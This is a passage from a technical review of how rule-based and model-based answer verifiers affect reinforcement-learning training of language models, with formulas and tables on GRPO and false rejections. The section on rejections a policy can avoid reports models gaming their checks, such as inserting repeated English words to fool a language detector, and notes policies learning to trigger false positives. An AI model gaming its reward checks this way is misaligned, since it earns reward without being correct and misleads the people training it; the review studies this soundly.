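A training run consists of hundreds or thousands of updates, and each update changes the policy that generates the next batch of answers. The rate of wrong rejections can therefore fall, stay the same, or rise over the run, depending largely on whether the policy can learn to produce correct answers that the verifier accepts.

### Two kinds of error

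Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a verifier's errors random if they depend only on whether the answer is correct. The question and the wording of the response make no further difference. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the response, $c$ its true correctness (1 or 0) and $r$ the reward, random errors satisfy

$$P(r = 1 \mid x, y, c) = P(r = 1 \mid c)$$

For example, a verifier might reject each correct answer with a probability of one in five, regardless of how the answer is written. The policy can't influence those rejections, so the error rates stay constant for the whole run.

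Systematic errors depend on the question or the response. For example, a verifier might reject every correct answer whose unit is spelled out. If the policy starts to write "J" instead of "joules", the false-negative rate falls even though the verifier has not changed.

By this definition, all of a rule-based verifier's errors are systematic, since the program always gives the same verdict on the same response and reference. Researchers still study random errors because the mathematics is tractable and they can inject them at a known rate. Random errors are also a reasonable approximation when rejections depend on features that the policy can't learn to control.

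### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Let $F$ be the false-positive rate and $N$ the false-negative rate. A correct answer earns an average reward of $1 - N$, and a wrong one earns $F$. A single formula covers both cases:

$$E[r \mid c] = F + (1 - F - N)\,c$$

If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, the average reward for the question is $F + (1 - F - N)\,p$. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves $(1 - F - N)(c - p)$. With a perfect verifier, it would leave $c - p$. The false-positive rate on its own has dropped out, and random errors have multiplied the whole signal by

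$$J = 1 - F - N$$

$J$, which statisticians call Youden's index, equals recall minus the false-positive rate. When a verifier accepts almost no wrong answers, $J$ is nearly the same as recall. For Math-Verify, that is about 0.93 on mathematics and 0.47 on the general-domain questions that Huang and colleagues tested. The rules that Yu and colleagues tested had a $J$ of 0.90 on mathematics and 0.22 on general questions.

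GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the expected advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = F + Jp$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. In the running example, with a success rate of 30 percent, a recall of 0.47 and no false positives, the gap shrinks from 2.18 to 1.35. That is 62 percent of its original size, so the division has partly made up for the lost signal. At a success rate of 90 percent it makes matters worse, and the gap shrinks from 3.33 to 0.95, or 29 percent. A perfect verifier would give a rare wrong answer a large negative advantage, but random rejections hide it among many rejected correct ones.

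### Learning, drift and reversal

To follow the success rate over time, Rad and colleagues treat each question as a choice among a few recurring kinds of response, some correct and some wrong. With one of each and a small learning rate $\eta$, the success rate changes as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. If $J$ is above zero, the success rate climbs towards 100 percent. If $J$ is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness and the policy only drifts. If $J$ is below zero, wrong answers receive higher rewards than correct ones on average, and the success rate falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues summarise the case where $J$ is positive as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors slow training without changing where it ends. The policy must occasionally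 get the question right at the start, because at $p = 0$ the success rate does not change.

Their rule of thumb is that a $J$ of 0.5 doubles the number of steps. Because $\sigma$ also changes, the true factor depends on the stage of training. According to the equation, a policy trained with a recall of 0.47 and no false positives needs about 1.75 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier to go from 30 to 60 percent, 2.3 times as many to go from 30 to 90 percent, and seven times as many to go from 90 to 99 percent. Random rejections slow training most near the end, when the policy has few mistakes left to correct.

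Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python programming problems and flipping the verdicts of unit tests at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
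|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted. In the row with only false negatives, which is closest to a rule-based verifier on general questions, training gained 3.2 points, compared with 8.0 with true rewards. The runs were too short to tell whether more training would have closed the gap.

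### Why false positives cost more at first

The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and the formula for $\sigma$ offers an explanation. At a success rate of 12.8 percent, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4 percent of answers, so the rewards vary little and $\sigma$ is 0.19. The one with only false positives accepts 74 percent, most of them wrong, and $\sigma$ is 0.44. Dividing 0.3 by each gives gaps of 1.56 and 0.68. The few rewards in the first case all go to correct answers, while in the second the correct answers are lost in a crowd of rewarded mistakes. (Success rates differ between problems, so a calculation from the average is only approximate.)

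By the same formula, the order reverses once the policy gets more than half its answers right, and false negatives add more useless variation than false positives. Rad and colleagues derive a related result for the end of training, where the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives but only $1/t$ with them. They cite it to support their finding that false negatives were more tolerable, but it favours the verifier with false positives. The experiment is consistent with the theory because the model was still wrong most of the time.

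This comparison covers only random false positives. A policy can also learn to trigger systematic ones, which is a separate and greater danger.

### Experiments with flipped rewards

Critics of strict verification most often quote a result from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, in which Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and inverted the rewards for a random share of them. With rewards inverted on 40 percent of the problems, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent under true rewards. At 50 percent, where $J$ is zero, training failed.

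Llama-3.1-8B was much more fragile. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 30 percent of questions. $J$ was still 0.4, at which the theory predicts only slower learning. They attribute the failure to the model's weaker reasoning. The theory describes an average update taken in very small steps, and a weak model's run may stray far from that average.

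This experiment is a poor guide to wrong rejections for two reasons. Inverting the reward produces both false positives and false negatives, whereas a rule-based verifier produces almost only false negatives. More importantly, Qwen2.5-7B hardly needed correct rewards to do well on this test. When Lv and colleagues ignored the answer and rewarded the model for phrases such as "first, I need to", it peaked at 70.21 percent. That is within six points of its score with a reward that always checks the answer, so the test is a weak measure of how much inaccurate checking harms training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 do not carry over to the Llama and OLMo families. Gupta and Joshi report a possible reason. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 could reconstruct 54.6 percent of the problems,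 compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on Python problems with Qwen3-8B. Their score is the average share of unit tests that the model's programs pass. When they inverted whole groups of rollouts at random, the score stayed within one point of the clean result at rates up to 20 percent, fell 2.0 points below it at 30 percent, and dropped much further from 40 percent. These estimates are uncertain because there were only 90 validation problems, and a loss of up to 2.9 points at 20 percent is consistent with the data.

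The pattern of the errors mattered as much as the rate. At a 10 percent error rate, inverting the rewards of whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, close to the 0.900 reached with clean rewards, but inverting the rewards of individual rollouts gave 0.864. Only two runs support the lower figure, but it contradicts Lv and colleagues' argument that errors on individual outputs have minimal impact on final performance. The advantage formula may explain why individual errors do more harm. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, inverting all eight rewards leaves them equal and has no effect. Inverting only one gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65 and pushes the policy away from a correct answer.

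### How a delay becomes a lasting loss

"Rate, not fate" holds for training without a time limit, but developers usually fix the number of steps in advance and often lower the learning rate towards the end, so a policy that falls behind has no chance to catch up. If the theory of Rad and colleagues is right, this is why every setting with a positive $J$ below 1 in their Python experiment finished below the clean run.

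Regularisation, here GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting policy, can make the loss permanent. The policy settles where the pull of the rewards balances this penalty, whose strength is $\beta$, and random errors weaken only the rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that it then settles at a strictly lower success rate, however long training lasts. Applying their formula to the running example, which starts at 30 percent, gives these end points:

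| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Perfect verifier | Random rejections, recall 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 36% |
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 56% |
| 0.5 | Nearly 100% | 75% |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The permanent loss is negligible under a weak penalty and severe under a moderate one. Under a very strong penalty it is small again, because the policy hardly learns even from true rewards. The formula describes an idealised update, so the values of $\beta$ don't correspond directly to settings for a real run.

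In their own experiments, El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi connect the larger losses to a fixed number of passes through the data, a penalty of this kind, and the absence of clipping, GRPO's limit on how much credit one update can give. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points. Part of the damage a study attributes to a verifier may therefore come from the training settings.

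### Rejections that a policy can learn to avoid

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors by building them into a verifier that was otherwise perfect. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly, so the researchers always knew the policy's true success rate. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions, with four rollouts per question.

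The systematic false negatives depended on `\[`, the LaTeX token that starts a displayed formula. Both models used it often when trained with true rewards. One verifier rejected correct answers when the response contained the token, and another rejected them when the response lacked it. For comparison, two other verifiers rejected correct answers at random. The table shows the true success rate on 500 fresh questions.

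| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the token | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the token | 85.1% | 84.6% |

Egashira and colleagues classify all four kinds of false negative as merely delaying training. That describes Qwen well, but OLMo finished 13.5 points lower with 50 percent random rejections and 8.9 points lower when it had to use the token. Even with 16 attempts per question, OLMo solved only 87.0 percent of questions after training with random rejections, compared with 96.2 percent after clean training. More training steps might have closed the gap. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, they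 could run only 250 steps, and the delayed runs ended further behind the clean one.

When the verifier rejected responses that contained the token, both models finished within half a point of their results with a perfect verifier. They stopped using the token, and the verifier made no mistakes for the rest of training. A model can't avoid random rejections by changing its responses, so half of OLMo's correct answers still received no reward at step 500.

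Systematic false negatives alone seldom misdirect training badly, because a verifier that accepts no wrong answers rewards only correct ones. The policy can raise its reward for a while just by changing its format, but after that it can do so only by answering more questions correctly. When the verifier also gives false positives, the policy can raise its reward without being right more often.

Models can adapt even when the verifier initially rejects almost every correct answer. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that rejected correct answers whenever a language-detection program classified the response as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the detector misclassify the text. In both cases, the false-negative rate fell quickly and arithmetic improved, but after a longer delay than with the formatting token.

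Switching language did little harm to Qwen's true success on arithmetic, but a user who asked in English would not want an answer in Chinese. Smaller adaptations can be useful. For example, Gupta and Joshi cite a policy that learned to put its answers in a box so that Math-Verify could find them.

Both escapes required the policy to occasionally produce an acceptable response that training could reinforce. Egashira and colleagues argue that if the verifier rejects every answer to every question in some domain, training on that domain can at best plateau, because no response ever earns a reward. They report no experiment on this.

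### From notation to wording

None of these experiments used free-form answers to general questions, so applying their results there requires some extrapolation. The important difference is whether a single writing habit gets answers accepted on many questions.

A policy can usually learn to avoid rejections over notation. Once it learns to write "J" for energy, box its answer, or leave out a closing full stop, it will avoid the same rejection on every later question. These cases resemble the formatting token, and the likely effect is a delay. The same is probably true of units, since Xin found that unit errors hardly clustered within groups. Some attempts at a question may therefore already use an acceptable form, which training can reinforce.

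The policy never sees the reference, so it can't reliably match its exact wording. Suppose the reference is "secondary school teachers" and the verifier rejects "secondary school". The policy might learn to include the noun, but the reference for another question may leave it out. Likewise, no single rounding habit works for numbers if one reference has three significant figures and the next has four.

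The policy can still learn the general style of the references. If most are short noun phrases, it will probably stop answering in full sentences, and the verifier's recall should rise somewhat. The remaining rejections would then affect the policy much like random errors, since it could not predict which correct wording would pass. A better comparison for them would be the run in which OLMo lost half its rewards at random and finished 13.5 points behind, although that run used simple arithmetic and the loss could be very different on other tasks.

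Training on the same questions several times could make the problem harder to see, because the policy might memorise the accepted phrase for each question, which would raise the reward without helping on new questions. Egashira and colleagues used each question only once, so they could not observe this.

The policy would probably learn nothing from some questions. Math-Verify's recall on text answers could be as low as 3 percent, based on Yan and colleagues' results, and at that level most groups would contain no accepted answer even if the policy were often right. In a mixed dataset, most of the learning signal would then come from the numerical questions. A run on physics, law and history could end up training mostly calculation, and any improvement in law or history would depend on whether the reasoning carries over.

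It is unclear whether recall rises or falls over such a run. It should rise as the policy adapts to the rules, but Huang and colleagues found lower recall for stronger models, which solve more of the questions with awkward answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. For free-form answers, breaking these rates down by answer type would also separate the notation a policy has learned from the wording it still has to guess.

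## What the limitation costs in test scores

A developer whose rules reject many correct answers to general questions can train on those questions anyway and let those answers go unrewarded, leave the questions out, or rewrite them until the rules can check the answers. Researchers have measured how each choice affects test scores by training the same starting model in two ways and comparing the final scores.

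### Rules against a better verifier on general questions

In the most direct comparison, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on WebInstruct-Verified for 120 steps, once with rules built on Math-Verify and once with their own model-based verifier, keeping all other conditions identical. They tested both resulting models on seven mathematics tests and three multiple-choice tests: MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subject areas from physics to law; GPQA-Diamond, which asks graduate-level science questions; and SuperGPQA, which spans 285 graduate disciplines.

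| Test | Before training | Rules | Model-based verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 51.6 | 58.1 | 60.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 26.3 | 37.9 | 39.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 25.4 | 30.1 | 30.5 |
| Mathematics, average of seven | 40.3 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

Training with the model-based verifier produced higher scores than training with rules on every test, but by no more than 2.0 points. Training with rules still produced 76 percent as much improvement on MMLU-Pro and 89 to 96 percent as much on the other tests, although such rules had accepted only 22 percent of the answers that Gemini judged correct.

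The two-point gap is unlikely to come from luck in the choice of questions, because MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 of them and the gap's standard error is only about 0.6 points. Luck in a single training run could still explain it. The rule-based run reached about 58 percent near step 60 and then stayed flat, while the other run kept improving, so the gap was still growing when training stopped. With the model-based verifier and up to 400 steps, the same starting model reached 62.8 percent. The loss would have been nearly five points if the rule-based run had stayed at 58 percent for that long, and smaller if the rules had only delayed its improvement. Ma and colleagues do not report a longer rule-based run that could settle this.

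Huang and colleagues used the same questions to train a different policy, Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.4 to 41.4 with Math-Verify and to 45.0 with a hybrid verifier, which uses a language model to recheck answers that the rules reject. The 3.6-point gap between the two verifiers was wider than those they had found in mathematics. They conclude that false negatives may do more harm as training data become more diverse.

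GPQA-Diamond is too small to support that conclusion. It has 198 questions, so the three scores correspond to 72, 82 and 89 correct answers, and the gap between the verifiers is seven questions. For two independent scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.414 \times 0.586 + 0.45 \times 0.55}{198}} \approx 0.050$$

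The standard error of the seven-question gap is 5.0 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −6 to +13 points. The true standard error is probably smaller because the two models answered the same questions. It depends on how often one model was right where the other was wrong, and would be 3.9 points if that happened on 30 percent of the questions. The gap would be statistically significant only if the models differed on no more than about a dozen of the 198 questions, and two separately trained models usually differ on many more.

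The same caution applies to GPQA-Diamond in Ma and colleagues' table, where the two verifiers are three questions apart.

### Similar losses in mathematics

If losses in test scores follow rejection rates, they should be much smaller in mathematics. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two mathematics datasets and averaged its scores over six tests, using the best checkpoint from each run. On DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems, the average rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with rules and to 57.3 with the hybrid verifier. On Skywork-OR1, after 700 steps, the average was 58.7 with rules and 60.6 with a hybrid verifier that used Ma and colleagues' model.

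| Training questions | Recall of Math-Verify | Gap in final score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 0.94 | 2.3 points |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.88 | 1.9 points |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 0.47 | 3.6 points |

The share of correct answers that the rules reject rises almost ninefold from the top row to the bottom, while the gap rises by about half. The tests and the rechecking models differ between rows, and the last gap is very uncertain, so the table isn't enough to establish an exact relationship. But nothing in it suggests that test scores fall in proportion to recall.

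The averages also depend heavily on a few small tests. On DeepScaleR, the largest difference was 5.1 points on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 questions. Without that test, the average gap would be 1.7 points. On Skywork-OR1, the hybrid verifier led by 6.6 points on AMC, another American competition, but trailed by 3.3 on the Minerva test.

To test rules where they should do particularly badly, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 Big-Math questions that had already produced false negatives. They used either Prime Verifier alone or Prime Verifier with TinyV, a small language model that rechecks the answers Prime Verifier rejects. Adding TinyV raised the average score on four tests from 51.8 to 54.5.

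| Test | Prime Verifier | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.4 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7 | 32.4 |

About 95 percent of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues selected because their answers are hard for rules to check. The ten-point difference on that test is more than twice its standard error. On the other three tests, the two models are 0.2 points apart on average, and the AMC deficit is a single question. When training started instead from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the model with more mathematical training, TinyV gained 6.4 points on HardVerify-Math and an average of 1.6 on the other three.

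The grading may have affected this pattern. Xu and colleagues used a language model to grade HardVerify-Math but the rule-based Prime Verifier for the other three tests. A policy trained with Prime Verifier is rewarded for writing answers in forms it accepts, so grading with it may have understated TinyV's benefit on those tests.

### When the rules fail on most answers

The losses can be far larger when nearly all the training answers are hard for rules to check. Aggarwal and colleagues built the Principia Collection, about 249,000 synthetic graduate-level questions whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 1,000 steps on either this collection or DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers, with either Math-Verify or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. Before training, the model averaged 13.3 across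 eight test sets.

| Training questions | Math-Verify | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 28.7 | 30.5 |
| Principia Collection | 16.3 | 31.8 |

The loss from using rules was 1.8 points on DeepScaleR, in line with the other mathematics results, but 15.5 points on the Principia Collection, where the model made only 16 percent of the improvement it could have made. Training with rules also damaged skills the model already had. Its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 12.5 to 5.5, while the run with GPT-OSS-120B raised it to 22.7.

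False negatives are probably not the only cause. Human labels collected by Aggarwal and colleagues show that Math-Verify also accepts some wrong answers of this complexity, and a policy can learn to produce more of them. Training with a 1.5-billion-parameter model-based verifier gave a final average of 9.5, which was lower than training with the rules and below the starting model. GPT-OSS-120B had a further advantage because it had written the questions and supplied the reference answers by majority vote, so training with another strong verifier might have raised scores somewhat less.

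*Hybrid Reinforcement* reports a smaller experiment of the same kind. The researchers ran a rule-based verifier on sampled answers to mathematics questions and split the questions by whether the answer passed. They drew 2,000 questions from each group to train Qwen3-4B-Base, which they had first taught to answer in a consistent format. The last two columns show results with model-based verifiers, the first from Ma and colleagues and the second an ordinary 7-billion-parameter assistant.

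| Training questions | Test questions | Before | Rules | Ma and colleagues' verifier | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the rules | Easy to check | 48.2 | 58.3 | 58.6 | 58.1 |
| Passed the rules | Hard to check | 47.1 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| Failed the rules | Easy to check | 48.2 | 47.4 | 53.8 | 55.6 |
| Failed the rules | Hard to check | 47.1 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.5 |

When the model trained on questions that had failed the rule-based checks, rule-based rewards did not improve its scores on tests with easily checked answers, while the model-based verifiers raised them by 5.6 and 7.4 points. On tests with hard-to-check answers, the verifiers led to equal scores.

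One possible reason for the tie is that Ma and colleagues' model-based verifier was not always more accurate than rule-based checking. On 750 responses to HardVerify-Math, it accepted 50 percent of correct answers and 6 percent of wrong ones, while the rule-based Math-Verify routine in the verl library accepted 68 percent of correct answers and no wrong ones. That comparison did not include the other model-based verifier.

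### A rule-based run that kept up

The strongest evidence that rule-based verifiers lower scores only slightly comes from Yu and colleagues, who were arguing for RLPR, a method without a verifier. RLPR bases rewards on the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer. They removed the math questions from Ma and colleagues' dataset, kept about 77,000 general questions, and trained three models both with rule-based rewards and with RLPR. The scores are averages over seven tests.

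| Policy | Before | Rules | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |

In the same evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter General-Reasoner model, which Ma and colleagues had trained with their model-based verifier, averaged 52.0. The rule-based run scored slightly higher, even though the model-based verifier should have accepted many more correct answers.

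This comparison does not isolate the effect of the verifier, because General-Reasoner came from a different training run, with mathematics in its data and different settings. The gaps are also too small to be reliable evidence of a difference. The model trained with rules is 0.6 points from General-Reasoner and 1.0 from RLPR, while the gap between two runs' seven-test averages would have a standard error of about 1.8 points if their errors were unrelated, or somewhat less because both models answer the same questions.

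Even if RLPR's advantage is real, recovered false negatives would not explain all of it. RLPR also filters out questions on which the rewards barely vary. Without that filter, its scores on TheoremQA and Minerva fell to 52.5 and 55.1, almost the same as the rule-based run's 52.2 and 54.9. Its rewards are also graded rather than only 0 or 1, and *Hybrid Reinforcement* suggests that grading can help by itself. On questions that had passed the rules, adding graded scores from a reward model raised the result on easily checked tests from 58.3 to 62.0.

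The loss was clearer for Llama. Rules gave it 43 percent of the improvement that RLPR did, compared with 92 percent for Qwen. The largest difference, 8.3 points, was on 638 general questions that Yu and colleagues held back from training. The cause is unknown, but faulty rewards also harmed Qwen less than Llama in the experiments by Lv and colleagues, and less than OLMo in those by Egashira and colleagues. The other comparisons of rules with model-based verifiers described here all started from Qwen models, so they may understate how much rules limit improvement in other model families.

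These studies also report only one training run for each verifier, whereas Rad and colleagues repeated each setting five times, so no single two-point gap is reliable. Training with the better verifier did produce higher scores in most of the pairs, which is stronger evidence than any one result, although several of the research teams were presenting their own verifier or reward.

### The price of leaving questions out

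Developers often avoid false negatives by leaving the questions that cause them out of training. Xu and colleagues note that questions whose answers contain natural language or complicated notation are often missing from both training and test sets.

Even a dataset built for general reasoning goes through heavy filtering. Ma and colleagues started with about 5 million web-crawled entries. They dropped those without a clear human-written answer, then used a language model to keep only questions with short, checkable answers, which left about 1 million. This would have excluded a question such as why a war began, with a paragraph as its answer. They also removed mathematics below university level and questions that Gemini answered correctly in all eight attempts or in none, which left about 230,000. If rules had marked Gemini's answers, this last step would also have removed questions whose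 reference answers the rules can't match.

To estimate what a mathematics-only diet costs, Ma and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on their full collection and on its mathematics questions alone.

| Policy and training questions | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SuperGPQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, all subjects | 58.9 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 48.5 |
| 7B, mathematics only | 56.9 | 32.8 | 29.8 | 49.1 |
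| 14B, all subjects | 66.6 | 43.4 | 39.5 | 53.9 |
| 14B, mathematics only | 64.8 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 48.6 |

On SuperGPQA, the smaller model scored 4.4 points lower when trained on mathematics alone than when trained on the full collection, and the larger model scored 3.9 points lower. The untrained 7B model scored 26.7 on this test, and training on mathematics alone produced well under half the improvement that the full collection did, but on MMLU-Pro it produced 9.2 of the 11.2 points. The larger model also scored 4.5 points lower on GPQA-Diamond with mathematics alone, a difference of only nine questions. The full collection also contains more questions, so the comparison combines the effects of variety and quantity.

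General questions lowered the smaller model's mathematics score by 0.6 points but raised the larger model's by 5.3. The larger model's gain would be remarkable if it held up, since it implies that physics and finance questions taught the model more mathematics than extra training on mathematics did. But each condition was run only once, so the gain may be chance variation in training.

Other evidence suggests that good mathematics data can make up for much of the missing variety. In Ma and colleagues' main results, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was also trained from Qwen2.5-7B, but on mathematics, scored 59.4 on MMLU-Pro, slightly above General-Reasoner's 58.9. It trailed by 1.4 points on SuperGPQA and by 7.9 on TheoremQA, a benchmark of problems that require applying theorems from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers used their own data and settings,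 so this is not a controlled comparison either.

### Poorly checked questions or none

General questions can be worth including even when a developer has only rule-based verifiers. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B twice with rules, changing only the questions. The model trained on general questions scored 52.2 on TheoremQA and 54.9 on Minerva, compared with 50.3 and 50.6 for the model trained on a mathematics set. It scored higher on both tests even though the rules distinguished correct from wrong answers poorly on general questions and well on mathematics.

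In the Principia results, by contrast, training on the easily checked DeepScaleR questions with Math-Verify as the verifier led to an average score of 28.7, while training on the Principia Collection with the same verifier led to only 16.3. The best run on the Principia Collection reached 31.8, so a developer limited to rules would have scored about 3 points lower with DeepScaleR and more than 15 points lower with the Principia Collection. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, training on an equal mixture of questions that had passed and failed the rules, rather than only on those that had passed, lowered scores by 2.2 points on the easily checked tests but raised them by 1.8 on the others.

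The difference probably comes from how many of the added questions the rules can score. Ma and colleagues' collection includes numeric and multiple-choice answers as well as free-form ones, so adding subjects also adds reward signals. The Principia Collection has no such easily scored answers.

Xu and colleagues argue that training on easily checked questions also prepares a model poorly for hard-to-check ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with Prime Verifier on 5,000 DeepScaleR questions, and it scored 53.0 on HardVerify-Math. Training with the same rule-based verifier on 5,000 Big-Math questions known to cause false negatives gave 58.6, and adding TinyV gave 68.7. Changing the questions therefore added 5.6 points, and changing the verifier added about 10. However, half of HardVerify-Math comes from Big-Math, which favors a model trained on other Big-Math questions. Xu and colleagues also selected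 the Big-Math training questions for difficulty but drew the DeepScaleR questions at random.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* contradicts the claim on the same test. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as verifier, training on questions whose sampled answers passed the rules gave a score of 68.0 on HardVerify-Math, while training on questions whose answers failed them gave 57.2. But the paper counted a question as hard to check whenever its sampled answer failed the rules, so that set must also include questions the model got wrong, and perhaps some with faulty reference answers. A fair test would match the two sets for difficulty and vary only the form of the answer.

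### Rewriting the answer

Developers can also keep a question and change what it asks for. DAPO rewrites competition problems so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer is (1 + √5)/2, for example, the new question can describe the answer as (a + √b)/c and ask for a + b + c, so the rules only need to check for 8. Nemotron-CrossThink, a training collection that extends beyond mathematics, puts some questions into multiple-choice form. Multiple choice works for almost any subject, whereas the whole-number method needs an answer with a fixed algebraic form, which most questions in law or history don't have.

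An experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues suggests that restricting training to multiple-choice questions does far more damage than restricting it to questions with numerical answers. For each subject in the Principia Collection, they generated new questions with numerical answers and others with four, six or ten options, then trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on each format.

| Answer format in training | PrincipiaBench (free-form) | SuperGPQA subset (multiple choice) | GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | AIME 2024 (numbers) |
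|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 20.5 | 18.1 | 12.5 |
| Mathematical objects | 29.7 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 22.7 |
| Numbers | 27.3 | 46.1 | 43.5 | 27.0 |
| Multiple choice | 25.0 | 34.7 | 29.3 | 17.7 |

Training on numerical answers lowered scores on free-form mathematical objects by 2.3 points but did not lower the overall score on the multiple-choice tests. Training on multiple-choice questions gave the lowest score in every column, even on multiple-choice tests, where it scored 11 to 14 points below the other formats.

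Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the options encourage shortcuts. The policy can test each option against the question, or eliminate the implausible ones, without deriving the answer. Guessing is another likely problem. If a policy guesses among four options eight times, the chance of at least one correct guess is $1 - 0.75^8$, or about 90 percent. GRPO then rewards the reasoning that preceded the correct guess. The rule-based check is still accurate, since the chosen option is correct, but the reward becomes a weaker sign of good reasoning.

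This experiment used only synthetic questions on mathematical and physical subjects. It is unclear whether multiple choice does similar harm in history, because the options harm training by letting the policy skip a derivation, and reasoning in history may depend less on derivations.

### Why the losses are smaller than the rejection rates

This is partly because GRPO gives larger advantages to accepted answers when the rules reject others, and because random rejections mostly delay learning.

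A second reason is that reasoning skills carry over between questions. The mathematics-only run of Ma and colleagues' 7B model came within 2.0 points of the full run on MMLU-Pro, though the gap was larger on SuperGPQA. If removing every general question lowers the MMLU-Pro score so little, rejecting some of the correct answers to those questions should also lower it little, unless the rejections make the policy worse than it would be without those questions.

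Early improvement also comes partly from learning to give a usable answer. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Aggarwal and colleagues measured only 18.1 percent for Qwen3-4B-Base, which suggests that the untrained model often failed to give a usable answer. Training with almost any verifier can teach a policy to finish its response and mark its choice. Rules produced 76 to 96 percent of the improvement in Ma and colleagues' experiment, but this range therefore overstates how much of the reasoning gain they preserved.

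The reward in that experiment may have made the rules more effective than their 22 percent acceptance rate suggests. To discourage long answers, Ma and colleagues subtracted up to 0.5 from the reward of an accepted answer if its length differed from the reference's. This penalty also pushes the policy towards the terse style of the references, which rules match more easily. Since they changed only the verifier, the penalty presumably applied to both runs.

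Finally, the comparisons are between two imperfect verifiers. In the tests with human labels, Ma and colleagues' model-based verifier separated correct from wrong answers on general questions only somewhat better than the rules did. So even if the gap between the two runs is small, the loss relative to a perfect verifier could be larger. GPT-OSS-120B is the strongest verifier in any of these comparisons, but Aggarwal and colleagues used it only on math and physics questions.

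### What multiple-choice tests cannot show

Most of the evidence on general questions comes from MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA, which are all multiple-choice tests. The main harm from rule-based rewards should appear when a policy has to answer in its own words, which these tests never require.

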